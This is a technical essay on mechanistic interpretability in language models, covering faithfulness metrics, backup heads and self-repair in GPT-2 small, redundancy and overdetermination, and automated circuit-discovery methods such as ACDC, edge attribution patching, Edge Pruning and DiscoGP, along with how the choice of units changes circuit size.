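The choice of metric can hide components or make a circuit look better than it is. In Zhang and Nanda's 2023 comparison, when words in the prompt were replaced, logit difference detected both negative name movers in GPT-2 small, but probability detected only one. Probabilities are also hard to compare across runs because they do not rise evenly with logits. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise its token's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. Accuracy is worse for exploratory work. If many components each contribute a little, it may register only the one that pushes the right answer into first place.

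Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the logit difference, but it can mislead too. It is the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's, so it rises if the wrong answer's logit falls. A corrupted run starts with high confidence in the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model can look like a partial recovery.

Scores based on the logit difference can also exceed 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness score of 3.48 for a circuit in the small model Pythia-70M, on one type of temporarily ambiguous sentence, meaning that the circuit had a far stronger preference than the full model. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that lower the score. For the same reason, a circuit with half of the components that raise the score and none of those that lower it might score close to 1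 while omitting most of the mechanism. One alternative is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens and penalises a deviation in either direction, but it also registers many changes unrelated to the behaviour under study.

### Backup heads and self-repair

GPT-2 small has redundancy like that of the four-component network, but only partial. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three main name movers. On their prompts, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup name movers nearly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. The fall alone would suggest that the main name movers account for about 11% of the model's preference for the right name.

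Gong and colleagues then ablated the name movers while holding the backup heads at their outputs from the intact model, which is the remedy needed in the preemption example. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, for a total drop of about 0.85, three times the earlier drop.

McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that in Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, other layers compensate when one layer is disabled. They called this the hydra effect. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the compensation made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A researcher would still see the remaining 30%, which is often enough to detect an important component but not to estimate accurately how important it is.

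Researchers now usually call this self-repair, and they disagree about its mechanism. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda attributed part of it to LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before a component reads it. If an ablation shrinks the stream, the rescaling enlarges what remains. They also found neurons in late MLP blocks that normally counteract an earlier head's output, and do so less when that head is ablated. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

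The rescaling seems to be a minor factor in the cases researchers examined in 2026. When Gong and colleagues repeated their experiment with the scaling fixed at its original values, the backup heads' importance still grew about 80% as much as before. In the true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response.

Ahmad and colleagues do propose a single explanation, which is that the compensating parts were active all along. In each of four models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried a little over half of the preference for the right verdict. They changed the dose applied to those neurons and measured how much each of 81 downstream units contributed. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a straight line:

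$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here *own* is the part of the unit's contribution that does not depend on the upstream neurons, and γ is the strength of the connection to them. If γ is negative, the unit's contribution rises as the upstream signal weakens. The researchers call such units counterweights and found 52 of them. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well, which suggests a steady coupling. The contribution of a backup that switched on only after a failure would stay flat until some threshold and then rise.

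One head in GPT-2 small lowers the score of whatever token the model is about to predict. Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so this head suppresses "Mary" less. The output partly recovers, even though nothing has taken over the name movers' role. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten of the IOI heads and found that seven followed the straight-line rule, all seven as counterweights.

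But their main experiments cover only one task and one output position, and the relationship stops being linear at large doses. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also describes a response that is hard to explain by direct opposition alone. In Pythia-410M, removing ten retrieval heads one by one gradually increased the response of backup heads and reduced copy suppression almost to zero. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not produce the backup response, so the backup heads must have been responding at least partly to indirect effects of the ablation.

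### Mueller's argument about missed causes

Mueller argues that these are examples of a general fault in methods that change one component at a time. Such methods apply a version of the but-for test, which no single cause passes when the effect is overdetermined. Mueller expects this redundancy to be common in neural networks because a layer contains many neurons that act at once, and because researchers can often remove large parts of a model with little loss of performance.

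Components can mask each other's effects without being exact duplicates. Suppose one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both raise the activation of a third neuron that predicts country names. If either is enough to bring the third neuron close to its maximum, ablating just one has little effect. A researcher who tests only questions that mention both kinds of term may conclude that neither neuron matters. More varied questions would reveal the difference between the two neurons.

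Mueller also discusses preemption, and suggests that a simple ablation would find the active cause but miss the backup. This is true only if the backup cannot fully replace the active cause. In the preemption network, ablating C alone leaves the output unchanged, so a researcher would miss both C and its backup. The name movers in GPT-2 small are detectable because their backups do not replace them completely.

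Mueller argues that the methods can miss redundant components even if continuous activations give them some small effect, because researchers normally keep only components whose effects exceed a threshold, which turns a continuous measure into a yes-or-no judgement. Mueller also objects to accepting a few missed components to keep the search tractable, because the omissions would not be random. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, the methods would consistently miss those kinds.

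Mueller also concedes the argument's main weakness, which is that as of 2024 nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination, as opposed to preemption, in a large language model. When several components push the output in the same direction, their effects often add up, so patching any one of them alone reveals its effect.

Ablation can miss causes even without redundancy, because dependence is not always transitive. In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a component in a network may affect an intermediate result without changing the final output. Marks and colleagues found a circuit that Pythia-70M uses to continue numbered lists, in which a feature for "the next item"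 had no inputs. Mueller measured effects on that feature instead of on the output, and found a chain of earlier features that detect single numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences.

### Recovering redundant components

Since the trouble comes from testing components one at a time and in one direction, researchers have tried combining noising with denoising and testing components in sets. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the connections in a circuit into three kinds of gate. At an AND gate, the receiving component needs all of its inputs. At an OR gate, any one input is enough, and at an ADDER gate, the inputs contribute separately. When inputs are noised or denoised one at a time, connections that appear only under noising belong to AND gates, those that appear only under denoising belong to OR gates, and those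 that appear under both belong to ADDER gates.

Chen and colleagues show that the smallest circuit with the best faithfulness score contains every edge of each AND and ADDER gate but only one edge of each OR gate. So even a perfect search for the smallest sufficient circuit will discard real alternatives. Which alternative it keeps can depend on the order of the search or its random starting point.

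They applied the scheme to IOI in GPT-2 small. Removing one edge of an OR gate had little effect, as expected, partly because they had selected those edges for being invisible to noising. A more informative result is that the OR gates almost always received edges from heads with the same role, and the AND gates from heads with different roles, though neither fact was an input to the method. Circuits that combined noising and denoising were about as faithful as ordinary circuits of the same size, but removing them from the model did more damage. Sorting the edges into AND, OR and ADDER depends on finding roughly the same number by noising as by denoising, because a longer list from either one would make ADDER edges look like AND or OR edges. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) adopts the same combination of noising and denoising.

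In the four-component network, combining single noising with single denoising would identify C as part of an OR gate but miss A and B, which form an AND gate inside one branch of that OR gate. Chen and colleagues assume for their analysis that each gate connects directly to the output, and acknowledge that effects are hard to separate when there are other gates in between.

Ablating again after a first discovery does solve it. Once denoising has revealed C, the researcher can ablate C and test the others in the model that remains. Switching off A or B now silences the output, while switching off D still does nothing. Gong and colleagues turned this into a general method. For a known set of components S and a candidate u, they compute

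$$\text{score}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}})$$

where z is the list of output logits after ablating the components in the subscript and ℰ measures the size of a change in the logits. The score shows how much more a candidate matters once S is gone. It needs only two runs per candidate for each input, plus two that all the candidates share.

With the three name movers as S, they ranked the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small. A backup head ranked above a non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they instead removed sets of three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the rankings identified the backups no better than chance, so the ranking depended on which heads they removed and not only on how much they disturbed the model. Evidence from other mechanisms is weaker.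 The score agreed in direction with an independent measure of repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

They also prove that the first discovery cannot be skipped in general. While the rest of the model is intact, a completely silent backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations, the same derivatives and the same effect when ablated, so no score based on those measurements can tell them apart. The weights might still help distinguish them. In the models Ahmad and colleagues studied, units whose input weights aligned with the upstream neuron's output weights tended to respond more strongly to changes in it, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82.

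The method also needs a first component that has an effect when patched alone. Suppose the output fires if A and B are both on, or if E and F are both on. Noising or denoising any single component then has no effect, so the researcher has to test pairs. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. The effects of patching individual components do not set limits on the effect of patching a group. Vaidyanathan and colleagues gave all 144 heads their activations from a corrupted prompt, which lowered the logit difference by 3.68. Doing this to only the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered it by about 4.7.

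### Whether an inactive backup is part of the cause

Heimersheim and Nanda acknowledge that backup heads complicate the definition of a circuit. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition of actual causation, a backup head that contributes nothing to the output on a given input is not an actual cause of that output. An explanation of why GPT-2 small preferred "Mary" in a particular sentence should therefore omit any head that contributed nothing to that preference.

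Wang and colleagues included the backups because they wanted a circuit that responds to damage as the model does. Such a circuit also describes what would happen under damage that did not occur, which is necessary for predicting the effect of an edit. Gong and colleagues go further and argue that a causal explanation of a self-repairing model should describe how responsibility shifts after a failure. That seems right for editing a model and for verifying that a capability is gone, but an explanation of a particular output would then include components that did nothing to produce it.

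For IOI the choice is less stark, because the backups already contributed 0.57 to the logit difference before Gong and colleagues removed anything. Evidence from Ahmad and colleagues suggests that at least some of them are connected to the signal that the name movers carry even without an ablation. The backups are minor causes in the intact model that become major ones after an ablation, and whether a minimal circuit includes them depends on its tolerance.

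A circuit may respond to ablation much as the full model does and still contain the wrong heads. Gong and colleagues measured how far a circuit's response to losing the name movers differed from the full model's. The gap was 0.47 for the main circuit without backups and fell to 0.24 when they added the eight heads with the highest scores. It fell to 0.18 with heads chosen by a cruder method, based on their large effects after the name movers were removed. But ablating these heads changed the model's behaviour in ways that ablating the documented backups did not, including on unrelated text.

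*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what an intervention can establish with the example of a researcher who changes an activation and finds that the model refuses more or fewer requests. The result supports the claim that intervening there affects refusals under the conditions tested. It does not show that the activation is *the* mechanism of refusal, since changing other activations might have the same effect, or that the effect will persist against new attempts to get round the refusal. Likewise, disrupting a behaviour by ablating a circuit shows that the circuit affects the behaviour, but not that it is the only place where the behaviour could be located.

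They call the remaining possibilities an equivalence class, meaning a set of hypotheses that the available experiments cannot distinguish. Their example is a pair of iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The two look and weigh the same, and differ only in how they interact with a magnet. Similarly, a researcher cannot tell a silent backup from an idle head without removing the component that the backup replaces.

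## Algorithms that search for small circuits

Redundant components often show up only when researchers test them in sets, and there are too many sets to test them all. A graph with n edges has 2ⁿ subgraphs. Circuit searches usually count the edges into an attention head's query, key and value inputs separately. The query and key determine where the head attends, and the value determines what it copies. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, so the number of subgraphs has 9,781 digits.

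Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the search as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{C}\; \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}(p_G \,\|\, p_C)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 1 - \frac{|C|}{|G|} \geq c$$

Here G is the set of all edges in the model, C is the circuit, and p_G and p_C are the next-token probabilities that each produces. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them is zero if they are identical. The number c is the share of edges that the circuit must leave out, so the researcher fixes the circuit's size and searches for the most faithful circuit of that size. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) instead fixes how much accuracy the circuit may lose and searches for the circuit with the fewest edges.

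### The three criteria of Wang and colleagues

Before anyone automated the search, Wang and colleagues found their IOI circuit by hand and proposed three criteria for judging it. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the circuit C runs, and F(M) the average for the full model M.

Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. For the 26 heads it was 0.46.

Completeness requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to damage. For every subset K of the circuit's heads,

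$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. This would expose a researcher who had found only one of two identical parallel circuits. If K is the whole of that circuit, removing it leaves nothing of the researcher's circuit while the model still works, so the gap is large.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them: random subsets, whole groups such as the name movers, and values of K that a greedy search built one head at a time to make the gap as wide as possible. The random subsets and whole groups produced only small gaps, but the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's logit difference. The circuit therefore failed the test, and the true maximum could be higher because a greedy search can miss the worst subset. The subsets with large gaps mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious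 interpretation. Hanna and colleagues later wanted to show that their own circuits were complete, but concluded that the test took a lot of computation and that nobody knew how to choose sensible subsets for it.

Minimality requires that for each head v in the circuit there is some set K of other heads for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. In other words, v has to matter in at least one damaged version of the circuit. Wang and colleagues found such a set for all 26 heads, though for some the effect was as small as 1% of the original logit difference.

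This is a weak sense of "minimal", because the 26-head circuit passes even though the naive 13-head circuit inside it has a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. The backup heads qualify because K can be chosen freely, and they matter most after the name movers are removed.

### ACDC: deleting edges one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* presents ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that automates the patching experiments. It takes as input a graph, a set of prompts with corrupted versions, and a threshold τ.

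1. Start with every edge, and order the components from the output back to the input.
2. At each component, take the incoming edges in turn. Replace what the edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt, and measure the KL divergence between the full model and what remains.
3. If the divergence rises by less than τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise keep it.
4. Stop after the last component.

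ACDC produces a small circuit, but it does not minimise any overall quantity. The threshold τ limits how much each deletion can raise the divergence, but not the total increase. With τ at 0.0575, ACDC would accept twenty deletions that each raise the divergence by 0.05, for a total increase of 1. By comparison, the hand-found IOI circuit has a divergence of 0.44.

ACDC does not recheck an edge it has kept. It may keep a head's output edge and later delete all of the head's inputs. The head then carries only its corrupted value, so the output edge has no effect. ACDC therefore does not guarantee even the weak form of minimality in which no single edge can be removed. ACDC's developers removed such edges from their IOI circuit in a separate step.

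The circuit ACDC finds also depends on the order in which it tries deletions. Its developers built a one-layer transformer in which either of two heads was enough to produce the output, and ACDC deleted whichever head it tried first and kept the other. The order also changed the results on a small trained transformer that continues repeated sequences.

On IOI, ACDC never found the negative name movers when it used the logit difference, because these heads lower that score and removing them appears to improve the result. With KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds. An early version that tried to match the model's logit difference of about 3.55 was unstable, with values ranging from 1.5 to 5.0 within a single run.

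ACDC is also slow because it has to run the model again for each edge, and the 13-billion-parameter model CodeLlama-13B has 3.88 million edges. In 2026 Senthil Kumar found ACDC computationally feasible for only 8 of 32 combinations of model and task.

### Edge attribution patching: scoring every edge at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate runs with an estimate from calculus. For an edge from component u to component v, edge attribution patching (EAP) computes

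$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v L$$

where z_u and z′_u are u's activations on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇_v L is the rate at which the loss L changes with v's input on the clean prompt. Two forward runs and one backward pass, which computes all the derivatives, give a score for every edge. The researcher then keeps the k edges with the largest scores, positive or negative.

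EAP has no stopping rule, because the user chooses k. It also scores each edge with all the others intact, so it misses the same effects as single ablations and adds an approximation error. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects and overestimated them by about a factor of two. Still, EAP recovered the edges of hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP kept improved the results further.

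The approximation fails completely where the loss is flat. KL divergence, for instance, is zero for the unaltered model and cannot go lower, so all its derivatives there are zero and EAP cannot use it. Hanna and colleagues addressed this with integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring the importance of inputs. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the derivative over m blends of the two prompts:

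$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

where x and x′ are the initial encodings of the clean and corrupted prompts. They used m = 5.

Redundant inputs show the difference. Suppose a component computes

$$\text{output} = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - a - b)$$

and its inputs a and b are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Either input alone is enough to bring the output to 1. On the clean prompt a small change in a or b has no effect, so EAP gives both edges a score of zero. If the inputs rise evenly as the blend moves from corrupted to clean, EAP-IG measures the derivative at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. It is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the rest, so each edge gets a score of 0.4. EAP-IG would keep both inputs where ACDC keeps one. The resulting circuit is more complete than ACDC's and, for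 the same reason, not minimal.

Hanna and colleagues tested circuits of 30 to 2,000 edges in GPT-2 small, hoping to recover at least 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of its edges. They scored each circuit on the same scale as recovery from a patch, where 1 matches the full model. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were useless below 1,000 edges. Many of the edges it chose came from heads whose own inputs it had left out. After the researchers removed those heads, EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges were empty, a problem that EAP-IG avoided.

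On IOI, however, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness score of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits chosen from true patching effects soon passed 0.8. On a task about categories ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"), EAP-IG with KL divergence reached full faithfulness at 2,000 edges, but the circuits from true patching effects did not. Hanna and colleagues were suspicious of this result because EAP-IG might have missed heads that lower the score.

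EAP-IG also finds smaller circuits than EAP. Senthil Kumar compared them on four tasks and eight models, each time taking the smallest circuit whose accuracy was within 0.05 of the full graph's. Going by the averages, EAP needed about 2.3 times as many edges as EAP-IG, and adding edges in random order needed about 13 times as many. Recomputing the scores after each round of deletions made the circuits only about 9% smaller than EAP-IG's. A better ranking of edges evidently makes circuits much smaller, but none of these methods comes with a proof that no smaller circuit exists.

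### Learning which edges to keep

Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, adjusts all the edges together. It gives every edge from j to i a mask z between 0 and 1 and sets the input of component i to

$$\sum_j \left[ z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \right]$$

where y is the sender's activation in the current run and ỹ is its activation on the corrupted prompt. A mask of 1 keeps the edge, 0 ablates it, and values in between mix the two. The model's weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts the masks to reduce

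$$\mathcal{L} = D_{KL}(p_G \,\|\, p_C) + \lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2$$

The first term penalises a circuit whose predictions differ from the model's. In the other terms, s is the share of edges removed so far and t is the target share. Training also adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to keep pushing s towards t. At the end, a cut-off such as 0.5 is applied to each mask to determine whether to keep the edge.

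Edge Pruning trains its masks together, so the value of one edge can depend on which others remain. On an IOI dataset with 30 sentence templates, it matched the faithfulness of the next best method with 2.65 times fewer edges. In CodeLlama-13B, it found circuits with less than 0.04% of the edges, or about 1,550, that evaluated Boolean expressions as well as the full model did. Bhaskar and colleagues tested their circuits on examples they had not used in the search, which earlier work had usually not done. However, they compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP, so their results do not show that it beats EAP-IG.

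Gradient descent does not guarantee finding the best set of masks or the smallest. Barez and colleagues note that these methods usually find sparser circuits than scoring or deletion, but the results vary with random choices and settings such as the learning rate. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) uses EAP to discard weak edges before Edge Pruning begins. This saves work, but if EAP discards too many edges, it can remove components that matter only in combination, such as the S-inhibition heads in IOI.

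A flexible search can also find an apparent circuit in a network that doesn't contain one. ACDC's developers scrambled the weights of a trained transformer, which destroyed its ability to continue repeated sequences, and then searched the scrambled network for a subgraph that imitated the original model. Subnetwork Probing, an older method that learns masks for components, came closer to finding one than ACDC did, especially with zero ablation. The test did not include Edge Pruning, which was developed later.

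DiscoGP, introduced in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024), learns masks for individual weights as well as edges. It aims for a circuit that works when everything outside it is set to zero, so that the circuit cannot draw on background information in the replacement values. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, give its objective for edges as

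$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{fid}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{spars}} + \beta\, L_{\text{comp}}, \qquad L_{\text{spars}} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in E} \sigma(l_e)$$

The three terms stand for fidelity, sparsity and completeness, and α and β scale the last two. E is the set of edges, l_e is the number learned for edge e, and σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1, so the sparsity term smoothly approximates the share of edges kept. As *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) explains, the fidelity term rewards a circuit for reproducing the model's outputs, and the completeness term rewards it if the rest of the model performs badly without it. On three tasks, DiscoGP kept 2–3% of the edges and a similar share of the weights, with accuracy of at least 98%.

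The completeness term changes which circuits count as smallest. In a network whose output fires if A and B are both on or if C is on, {C} is sufficient, but the output still fires when C is removed. The same is true of {A, B}. The smallest sets that satisfy both the sufficiency and completeness terms are {A, C} and {B, C}, which are also the actual causes under Halpern's modified definition. Each set contains C, which is sufficient alone, and either A or B. Removing A or B disables the second route, but neither can run that route without the other. Adding a necessity requirement to a search for small sufficient circuits can therefore produce a circuit that includes part of a mechanism without the rest.

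### How the settings determine the size

Each of these algorithms has a setting that controls how many edges it keeps: τ in ACDC, k in EAP and EAP-IG, t in Edge Pruning and α in DiscoGP. The ACDC paper reports several results for the Python documentation task, in which a four-layer model must predict the next parameter name. A positive logit difference means the circuit favours the correct name.

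| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence from the model | Average logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.067, using logit difference | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Hand-found circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

Someone reporting "the minimal circuit" for this task could give 34, 98 or 258 edges. The 34-edge circuit favours the wrong name on average, so it is not sufficient by any ordinary tolerance, but ACDC returned it because each deletion had passed the threshold. The circuit ACDC found for IOI also varied with the threshold. At τ = 0.0575, ACDC kept nine heads, all from the published circuit. At τ = 0.00398, it kept 443 edges, including those of the negative name movers and of several heads to which Wang and colleagues had assigned no role.

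Sometimes researchers choose the circuit's size in advance. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes a search for a mask cut-off that would remove 98% of the edges. The procedure does not ensure that the remaining edges, about 2% of the total, include a path from the input to the output. Such a circuit can show which edges matter most at that size, but its size is not evidence of how much of the model the task requires.

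*Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits* proposes replacing these ad hoc cut-offs with a statistical test that limits the risk of including irrelevant edges. This would make the cut-off easier to justify, although a researcher would still have to choose an acceptable error rate. More generally, Barez and colleagues say that in practice a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically accounts for 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

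### Networks with planted circuits

Researchers can check these algorithms by testing whether they recover a circuit that someone built into a network, such as a transformer compiled by Tracr. The ACDC paper uses two Tracr programs, one that computes the proportion of x's in a list and has a circuit of 10 edges, and one that reverses a list and has a circuit of 15 edges.

ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at every threshold when it used zero ablation, but it did badly with activations from corrupted inputs, scoring 0.68 on the first program and 0.20 on the second. This score compares the true edges found with the false edges included across all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits perfectly with corrupted activations.

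Success on compiled networks is weak evidence of which settings to use on trained ones. Zero ablation was ideal for ACDC on the compiled networks, but on the Python task it gave a circuit of 177 edges with a divergence of 3.35, compared with 98 edges and 0.67 for corrupted activations at the same threshold. Compiled networks also contain little of the redundancy that causes problems elsewhere, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues found. InterpBench, a 2024 collection by Gupta and colleagues, partly addresses these limitations. Its transformers are trained by gradient descent to follow a chosen circuit, so they resemble ordinary trained models more closely than compiled networks do.

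Before such collections existed, researchers often judged algorithms by comparing their results with circuits found by hand. ACDC selected 68 edges for a task about completing a range of years, and all of them belonged to the 262-edge hand-found circuit. But hand-found circuits can be wrong. The one for the Python task favours the wrong name, partly because its discoverers had no software for testing individual edges and listed the ones they believed mattered. Overlap can mislead even when the hand-found circuit is good. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP's circuits shared most of their components with hand-found circuits but could still be unfaithful.

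### The MIB benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which a group led by Aaron Mueller released in 2025, avoids both the answer key and the choice of a single size. For most of its circuit tests, a method submits circuits of many sizes. If f(k) is the faithfulness score of the circuit that keeps a share k of the edges, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\, dk$$

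The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for methods whose circuits perform the task well, and it can exceed 1 if the circuits outperform the model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is best at 0 and penalises a circuit for doing better than the model as well as for doing worse. A method that leaves out every component that lowers task performance might therefore do very well on CPR and badly on CMD.

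Averaging over sizes removes the arbitrary threshold but makes the scores insensitive to differences among very small circuits. If a method's circuits have a faithfulness score of 0 until they contain 10% of the edges and 1 from there on, its CPR is 0.9. A method that needs only 1% of the edges scores 0.99, and one that needs only 0.1% scores 0.999. Shrinking the smallest faithful circuit from 1% of the edges to 0.1% makes it much easier to inspect but raises the score by only 0.009.

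Senthil Kumar reports that EAP-IG generally does best on this part of the benchmark. Chen, Jin and colleagues report that methods that learn masks tend to outperform the others, with DiscoGP doing best. The two rankings need not conflict, because DiscoGP's circuits have to work with zeros in place of the missing edges, while EAP-IG's usually receive activations from a corrupted prompt instead.

Chen, Jin and colleagues object to both kinds of test. Comparing a circuit with a planted one assumes there is a single correct circuit. Rewarding high performance from few components, as MIB does, assumes ever smaller circuits will converge on a unique core. If a trained model contains several different circuits that perform the task equally well, a method can score highly by finding any one of them.

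## How the choice of units changes the minimal circuit

The circuit sizes compared so far mostly count heads, MLP blocks and the edges between them, and counting different units would give different sizes. In the four-layer language model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, each MLP block contains about 4.7 million weights. A chain of three edges through all four blocks therefore contains 18.9 million weights, two-thirds of those in the model's layers. A single neuron in these blocks has 768 incoming and 768 outgoing weights. A circuit of 200 neurons has many more parts than the three-edge chain, but it contains only 1.6% of the blocks' weights. Either could be the smallest sufficient circuit for its own choice of units.

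### Heads and MLP blocks

The architecture defines heads and blocks, and researchers build circuits from them by patching, scoring or masking. Such a circuit can leave out much less of the model than its size suggests. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit contain about 5.1 million weights, but Wang and colleagues left all twelve MLP blocks running when they tested the circuit, and those blocks contain another 56.6 million. Together, the heads and MLP blocks contain 73% of the weights in GPT-2 small's layers.

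A circuit made of coarse units also has to include everything inside each unit. If one neuron in a 3,072-neuron MLP block matters to a task, a circuit made of blocks has to include all 3,072.

### Superposition

Smaller units would solve this problem if each had a single role, but many neurons are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network that has to represent more features than it has neurons spreads each feature over several neurons, so each neuron helps represent several features.

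Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, use a standard toy model that squeezes five input features through two hidden units and then reconstructs them:

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} W x + b)$$

Each column of W represents one feature as a direction in the two-dimensional hidden layer. Suppose the five columns have length 1 and point to the corners of a regular pentagon. If only the first feature is on, with a value of 1, the output before the bias and ReLU is 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Adding a bias of −0.31 and applying ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, leaves 0.69 for the first feature and zero for the rest. This method works as long as few features are on at once.

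The smallest circuit for the first feature includes both hidden units, which make up the whole hidden layer, unless the feature's direction lines up with one of them. Yet only one of the five columns of W contributes, and no choice of hidden units can separate that column from the other four.

Whether a neuron mixes several features also depends on what counts as a feature. In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) built two small networks by hand that sort points in a plane into quadrants. One has four neurons in its first layer, which separately detect positive x, negative x, positive y and negative y. For a point in the top right quadrant, two of them are inactive, so a circuit can omit them. The other network has only three first-layer neurons, so they have to encode mixtures of x and y. For example, a neuron that fires when x + y is positive counts as polysemantic if the relevant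 features are the signs of x and y. Bleher points out that the same neuron, with the same weights, would count as monosemantic if the axes were rotated.

### Neurons

Many researchers expected circuits made of neurons to be large because of superposition. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) seemed to confirm this with subject-verb agreement, in which a model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". Reproducing half of Pythia-70M's performance took about 1,500 neurons.

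Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Ablating those neurons removed nearly all of that preference, so they were necessary as a group.

Much of the difference comes from how the two studies define a neuron. An MLP block first computes a long list of activations, applying a nonlinear function to each one separately, and then mixes them into a shorter output. Arora and colleagues counted each activation before the mixing as a neuron. Marks and colleagues used the word for any single coordinate of a component's output or of the residual stream. Since no nonlinear function acts on those coordinates one by one, each is less likely to have its own role. In Llama, circuits made of MLP outputs had to be about 100 times as large as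 circuits made of the activations inside the block.

The method of choosing neurons also affected circuit size. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits remained somewhat larger than circuits of learned features. Arora and colleagues closed the gap with RelP, which, much like edge attribution patching, multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by a derivative. But RelP takes the derivative in a copy of the model with its nonlinear steps replaced by linear ones that give the same output on that input. They then tested the chosen neurons in the original model, with every other MLP neuron set to its average.

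The attention heads were not among the parts considered for the circuit, so they stayed active, as the MLP blocks did in the test of the IOI circuit. Neither circuit's size measures how much of the whole model the task needs.

A circuit's size also depends on whether one counts neurons or edges. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness score of 0.8. A circuit with few neurons can therefore still have far too many edges for anyone to read as a diagram.

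They also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the total of the top five logits, except 12 they excluded by hand. From the remaining 257 neurons, they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, but rescaling the "state" group did not change the top answer. Nobody showed that the 23 neurons suffice by themselves.

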